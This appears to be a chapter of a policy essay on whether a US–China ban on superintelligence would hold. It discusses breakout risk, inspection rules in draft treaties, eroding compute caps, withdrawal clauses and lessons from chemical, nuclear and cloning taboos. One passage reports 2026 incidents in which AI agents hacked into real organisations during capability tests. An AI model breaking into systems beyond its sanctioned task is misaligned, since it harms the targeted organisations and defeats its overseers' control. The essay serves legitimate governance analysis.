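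Cold War leaders also agreed on ways to avoid accidents before they limited their weapons. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree to limit long-range missiles until 1972. Both sides still built thousands of warheads in between. The hotline may have made later agreements easier, though, since governments that can talk during a crisis have less reason to assume the worst. In the race model, the dialogue might lower enmity even if it never limits capability.

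A limit on development could still come from the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced after Shenzhen. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump told Fox News he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but ruled out anything that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". That condition would probably exclude a low cap on training, though it might allow shared safety tests or a ban on superintelligence alone. The two presidents plan to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

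## Whether a ban on everyone would hold: breakout and stigma

A ban on superintelligence would put the United States and China under the same rule, but each could still fear a breakout, in which a party rushes, openly or secretly, to build superintelligence before others can respond. That fear could make the ban unstable even if every government wanted to keep it.

### The first to rebuild

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on conflict and cooperation, made this argument about nuclear disarmament in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009). He complained that supporters of abolition rarely asked why a world with no nuclear weapons would be safer than one with a few. No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, yet the United States invented, built and used them before the Second World War ended.

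Nuclear disarmament would destroy the weapons but leave the knowledge of how to make them. Schelling thought the useful question about any country was how many bombs it could produce and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two. India, which has already built some, might need only a few weeks. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer of a household refrigerator, so inspectors could never rule out a hidden stock. He expected any responsible government to hide some, because it would have to assume that the others did.

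If a major war then seemed likely, every former nuclear power would hurry to rearm. The first to succeed could bomb its enemies' laboratories while it built more weapons, or threaten to do so unless they surrendered. Knowing this, each would keep its rebuilding plans and target list ready at all times. "It would be a nervous world," Schelling wrote. He favoured large cuts in the American and Russian arsenals but did not want to trade a fairly quiet nuclear peace for a world in which any crisis could start a race to rearm.

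The first state to build superintelligence might gain even more than the first to rebuild the bomb, because it might be able to disable its rivals' weapons as well as their AI projects. But former nuclear powers would know how to rebuild their weapons, whereas nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence, so a government that broke the ban would be starting a research project that might fail. It would also gain nothing from a superintelligence it could not control. A ban would therefore be least stable if each government thought superintelligence was dangerous in its rival's hands but safe in its own.

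### How suspicion can break a ban

The invented figures used earlier for a leading state show how suspicion could undo a ban. The state gains 40 if both it and its rival comply, and 100 if it builds superintelligence first. It loses 50 if the rival does, and 1,000 in a catastrophe, which has probability p if anyone breaks the ban. Let x be the probability that the rival is secretly cheating. Suppose that two cheaters would have equal chances of winning, and that a race between them would be no riskier than a single project. The state then does better by complying if

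x < (1,100p − 60) / (1,025p + 15)

| Probability of catastrophe if anyone breaks the ban | Gain from cheating while the rival complies | Highest chance of a cheating rival at which complying is still better |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | None: cheating is always better |
| 6% | 34 | 8% |
| 10% | −10 | 43% |
| 20% | −120 | 73% |

At a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, neither state wants to be the only one to cheat, but each would cheat if it thought there was more than a 43 per cent chance that the other was cheating. Inspectors would only have to keep suspicion below that level, not prove that the rival was innocent. At a 6 per cent risk, either state would cheat if it put that chance at just over 8 per cent. Convincing governments of the danger and letting them check on each other would therefore both make the ban more stable.

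MIRI's draft agreement is weak on inspections because the United States or China could block a challenge inspection on its own territory. They are the first two members of the Executive Council, which can call for such an inspection only by consensus. A party accused of cheating must explain itself within five days, but it has to open a suspected site only if the Council calls for an inspection, and then within 24 hours. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, stopping an inspection takes a three-quarters vote. Permanent inspectors at declared data centres and the two countries' own intelligence services would help, but challenge inspections exist mainly to find undeclared sites.

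A government that could not get an inspection might use force instead. Scher and colleagues would allow parties to sabotage a forbidden project by cyberattack, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb it. The attacker would have to announce what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate.

This threat could deter a state from building a secret data centre, but it would also legalise the kind of pre-emptive attack that Schelling feared. A country that lost a data centre to a false alarm might not keep its promise. Such mistakes would be less likely if the accused party could not veto inspections, because governments could check a suspicion before acting on it.

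### A fixed cap loses its force

Even if nobody cheated, better training methods would gradually defeat a fixed cap. At the threefold yearly improvement cited in MIRI's draft, a run at the cap could after five years do what once took

3⁵ = 243

times as many operations. A legal run of 10²⁴ operations would then match one of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ at signing, which is just over half of what xAI used to train Grok-3. To keep the original effect, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10²¹, a level at which MIRI's draft does not even require permission.

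The limit on unmonitored chips would have to shrink just as quickly. It begins at 16 H100s, but after two and a half years a single H100 could do the same work, and after five years so could a fifteenth of one, which is roughly the power of a gaming computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary people's computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they accept research limits that they say they dislike.

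They also worry about sudden advances. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. Steady improvement would give the parties time to tighten the limits, but another invention like the transformer might not. Methods unlike today's might also need far fewer chips.

A research ban would not have to work perfectly to be useful. If it slowed efficiency gains to a factor of 1.5 a year, the computing power allowed under a fixed cap would be about 7.6 times as effective after five years. At 1.2 a year, it would be about 2.5 times as effective. The parties could correct for either by occasionally lowering the cap. Finke, whose hypothetical agreement limits only computing power, accepts that AI would keep improving under it. His agreement would be much easier to enforce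 in universities, but would delay superintelligence for less time.

There may be few enough AI researchers to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. They suggest interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and offering asylum to whistleblowers. But a small group working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be very hard to find, and its work might be the most important to stop.

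### How long a breakout would take

How much time others would have to respond depends mostly on whether the chips already exist. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-size one is 12 months. If training a superintelligence took 10²⁷ operations, about twice as many as Grok-3, a million H100s running at half speed would finish in about 23 days. The true number of operations is unknown, and might be much larger or smaller.

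| Starting point | Construction | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips already installed | None | 23 days | 23 days |
| New data centre, at the fastest speed so far | 4 months | 23 days | About 5 months |
| New gigawatt data centre, on the fastest planned schedule | 12 months | 23 days | About 13 months |

After five years of unrestricted research, the same training would take about two hours. Destroying the world's AI chips and chip factories would provide far more warning, since Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to build what it needed. They would still keep the chips, because people could go on using existing AI and because they believe inspectors can monitor how the chips are used. Keeping the chips makes the ban more attractive but leaves the means of a breakout in place, mostly in the United States.

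A state could also leave the treaty openly. The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal and the Chemical Weapons Convention 90 days. The nuclear ban treaty requires 12 months, and a party at war remains bound until the war ends. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement, which is shorter than in most of the 86 agreements he compares it with. He worries that a country outside the agreement could suddenly obtain enough chips to compete, and might overtake the members if they had to wait a year before resuming development. If no outsider could build frontier AI, he would include no withdrawal clause.

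MIRI's draft treaty requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, to protect the remaining members from the one that leaves. During that year, the departing state would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking machines, and it could still face sabotage or attack afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that this goes beyond earlier treaties. Belize could comply easily, but the United States would have to give up most of the world's AI computing power, and no other state could force it to do so.

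Under either plan, notice of withdrawal from a frontier state could set off the race that Schelling described. If Washington announced that it would leave in four months, Beijing would probably give notice the next day, and both would spend the four months preparing. As a possible remedy, each country could install switches that could permanently shut down the other's chips. Neither would then gain much by leaving first, but each would have to trust that hackers could not trigger the switches. Without these switches, Finke expects that a great power's main reason to comply would be to protect its reputation.

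### Stigma and taboo

Concern for reputation deters rule-breaking more when breaking the rule is a disgrace. Stigma is the disgrace attached to a weapon or practice, and a taboo is a prohibition so deeply accepted that leaders hardly consider breaking it. Richard Price argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that the stigma against gas drew on its existing association with poison, an old and dishonourable weapon, and on rules that prohibited its use altogether instead of trying to separate acceptable from unacceptable attacks. He did not think gas was stigmatised simply because it was worse than other weapons. It killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, around 1 per cent of the military dead, while shells killed far more.

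In 1899, before anyone had used gas on a large scale, governments agreed at The Hague not to fire projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gases. Germany still released chlorine at Ypres in 1915, but from cylinders, which the wording did not cover. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war more generally. The armies in Europe largely kept to it during the Second World War, although fear of retaliation may explain this as well as shame does.

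Nina Tannenwald tried to separate these motives in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) by comparing American decisions about nuclear weapons in 1945, in Korea, in Vietnam and in the 1991 Gulf War. If fear of retaliation were the only restraint, the United States should have been willing to use nuclear weapons against enemies that had none. She found that leaders seriously considered using them in Korea but became steadily more reluctant, and by 1991 treated their use as almost unthinkable. Schelling also distinguished the taboo from deterrence. He noted that John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, deplored the taboo, which suggests that Dulles felt it as a real constraint.

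The United States may have had other reasons not to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam. They would have had few good targets there, and using them would have alarmed American allies. The taboo has also restrained the use of nuclear weapons much more than their possession. A ban on superintelligence would need stronger restraint than that, because it would forbid states even to build it.

### What voters would accept

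Survey experiments suggest that the public's aversion to nuclear weapons depends heavily on how well the alternatives would work. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave Americans an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a laboratory in Syria. Respondents chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike that would kill similar numbers of civilians. When each had a 90 per cent chance of success, about 19 per cent preferred the nuclear strike. That rose to about 39 per cent when the conventional strike had a 70 per cent chance, and about 51 per cent when it had a 45 per cent chance.

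Sagan and Valentino described a more extreme hypothetical choice in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), in which the United States could either continue a ground war that would kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56 per cent of Americans preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 per cent when it would kill two million.

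These answers were hypothetical, and leaders who had to give the order might be more reluctant than people answering a questionnaire. But the answers suggest a risk for a ban on superintelligence, because many people who oppose building it might change their minds if they believed it would win a war or save their children from cancer.

Support for the nuclear ban treaty also depends on how people hear about it. Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog surveyed 1,333 people in Japan, and about 75 per cent wanted their government to join. Even among respondents who first read arguments against joining, a majority supported it. In a similar experiment with 1,219 Americans, they found that government arguments against the treaty, and information about what other people thought, could reduce support. Japan's government has still not joined, so a large majority in a poll may have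 little effect on government policy.

### The campaign to shame nuclear powers

The TPNW's supporters hope to turn public disapproval into pressure. *On Theories of Change* (Williams, 2026) describes their plan, which campaigners had already used against landmines and cluster munitions. The plan is to publicise the suffering a weapon causes, write the stigma into a treaty, and then use both to press governments that still have the weapon. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the coalition behind much of this work, has won support from hundreds of mayors and urged investors to avoid companies that make nuclear weapons. In 2019 the largest Dutch pension fund sold its investments in such companies.

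Williams thinks the plan has gone well by its own standards but has not produced disarmament. Several arsenals are growing. Sweden had supported the humanitarian campaign, but a Swedish government report in 2019 advised against joining the TPNW because doing so would rule out NATO membership. Sweden joined NATO in 2024. Only about half of the TPNW's parties had submitted the reports it requires. In a 2024 poll, 71 per cent of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons.

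Her main objection, which Perkovich shares, is that public pressure works mostly on democracies. If the campaign succeeded in Britain and France but not in Russia and China, only the democracies would disarm. She also doubts that a stigma survives when governments feel threatened. By her count, six countries have withdrawn from the treaty banning landmines because of worsening security in Europe. Supporters answer that they would expect change to begin in democracies, as it often has with human rights, and that the treaty was meant to be only one of several steps.

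The paper is partly a defence of American policy. Williams relies on interviews with US officials, and her publisher, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, designs American nuclear weapons. Five years is also a short time to judge a treaty meant to change attitudes. Even so, there is no known case of the TPNW removing a warhead. Williams credits the step-by-step approach of arms control with helping to cut the world's arsenals by about 90 per cent, but concedes that it has no clear way to get from a few weapons to none.

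A campaign against superintelligence would have the advantage of not having to persuade any state to give up something it already had. But it would put more pressure on democracies than on other states. Protesters can embarrass OpenAI's staff and investors much more easily than the staff of a Chinese state laboratory. If the stigma took hold only in the United States, it might restrain the leading country while leaving its main rival free, and American supporters of the race would certainly make that argument.

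### Secret programmes under equal bans

States have also secretly broken bans that applied equally to all. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its germ-weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. The Convention had no inspectors, and Soviet leaders kept denying the programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it only in 1992.

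Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, soon after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to strike. Inspectors supervised the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But the government had kept or remade some of its sarin, and it used the gas again in 2017, at Khan Shaykhun, according to a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW. The other parties imposed only a mild penalty four years later, when they voted by 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights.

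Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. The following year, Britain accused it of using the nerve agent Novichok against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, and a British woman later died from the poison. In 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine. Russia denies both charges. It lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in 2023, but it remains a party to the Convention.

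Williams points out that states accused of chemical or biological attacks consistently deny them, which implicitly recognises the norm. Stigma probably also makes such attacks rarer. But a government that is ashamed of a weapon may hide it, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for about twenty years. The world survived that programme, but a single secret project might be enough to end a ban on superintelligence, so stigma could not replace inspections.

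### Four conditions for a taboo

The history of chemical and nuclear weapons suggests that a taboo forms more easily when violations can be detected, the victims are visible, the weapon is not very useful, and having or using it brings no prestige. There are too few cases to prove that all four conditions are necessary, but superintelligence meets each of them poorly.

| Condition | Chemical weapons | Use of nuclear weapons | Superintelligence |
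|---|---|---|---|
| A clear line | Any use of poison gas in war | Any nuclear explosion in war | No agreed test, though a FLOP threshold could provide a rough one |
| Visible victims | Gassed soldiers, and later civilians in Iraq and Syria | The survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki | None |
| Low usefulness | Masks and changes in the wind reduced its value | Few good targets in most wars | Potentially enormous economic and military value |
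| Lost prestige | Most armies came to see gas as dishonourable | Use would bring disgrace, but possession still brings status | Companies and governments see it as a prize |

Drawing a line would be the easiest problem to solve. Diplomats could publicise a FLOP threshold as a simple red line that companies would be embarrassed to cross. However, a training run that used slightly more than 10²⁴ operations would harm nobody. Dozens of harmless systems have already passed that threshold, so people might stop taking it seriously. A higher threshold would be easier to respect but might not stop a dangerous system in time.

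Accidents could provide the victims. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. These events made loss of control easier to imagine, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. But nobody died, the systems were not superintelligent, and OpenAI began releasing a more powerful model in September.

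Opinion polls are more encouraging. Most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll opposed building superintelligence for now. But according to Finke, there is little data from outside countries such as the United States and Britain. Polls also do not show how much people would give up for a ban. Supporters of a ban would be competing with companies that expect enormous profits and a president who has ruled out costly regulation.

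Researchers' attitudes may matter more than voters'. If only a few hundred people are critical to frontier AI, making most of them ashamed to work on superintelligence would make a ban much stronger. Scher and colleagues argue that most researchers want to obey the law and keep respectable jobs, so making the work socially unacceptable would slow it. At present, though, building the most capable system is one of the most admired and best-paid things an AI researcher can do. Biologists once gained status from weapons work too, but few universities would be proud of it today.

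### A taboo before the first use

The taboos on gas and nuclear weapons grew stronger after people saw what the weapons did. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence cannot wait for a similar demonstration, because they fear that humanity would not recover from the first disaster. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, in which states prohibited the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently before any army had used them widely. But armies had many other ways to disable a soldier, and the protocol did not ban other military lasers.

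Human reproductive cloning is a better test because the ban is on creating something. In February 1997, Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Later that year, UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, adopted a declaration that countries should not permit human reproductive cloning. Dozens of countries made it illegal. In 2002, a company linked to a religious group claimed to have produced a cloned baby but never proved it. In 2018, Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned monkeys, which suggested that human cloning might be possible too, but nobody has confirmed a human clone.

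The ban on cloning human babies has held for almost thirty years without a binding worldwide treaty or any inspectors. France and Germany proposed a treaty at the UN in 2001, but the negotiations failed because some governments also wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for medical research, while others wanted to protect it. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. An AI treaty could fail over a similar question if nearly everyone opposed superintelligence but governments could not agree on whether to ban the frontier AI that might lead to it.

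Human cloning shows that a practice can become disgraceful before anyone has succeeded at it, but it meets the conditions for a taboo much better than superintelligence does. The birth of a cloned child is a clear line. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 cloned embryos, so people could easily picture the miscarriages and sick babies that human trials would produce. Human cloning also has no military use and little commercial value, since couples who want children have safer options. A country that refuses to clone people loses almost nothing if another country does it.

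The gene-editing case is less reassuring. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had altered. Most researchers in his field thought it far too early to try this, and other scientists condemned him almost unanimously. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The taboo had stopped nearly everyone else, but one scientist with a small team was able to break it. Superintelligence probably still requires far more people and equipment than that, which gives inspectors something to find. If better methods let a team as small as He's build it, a ban would depend almost entirely on nobody wanting to try.
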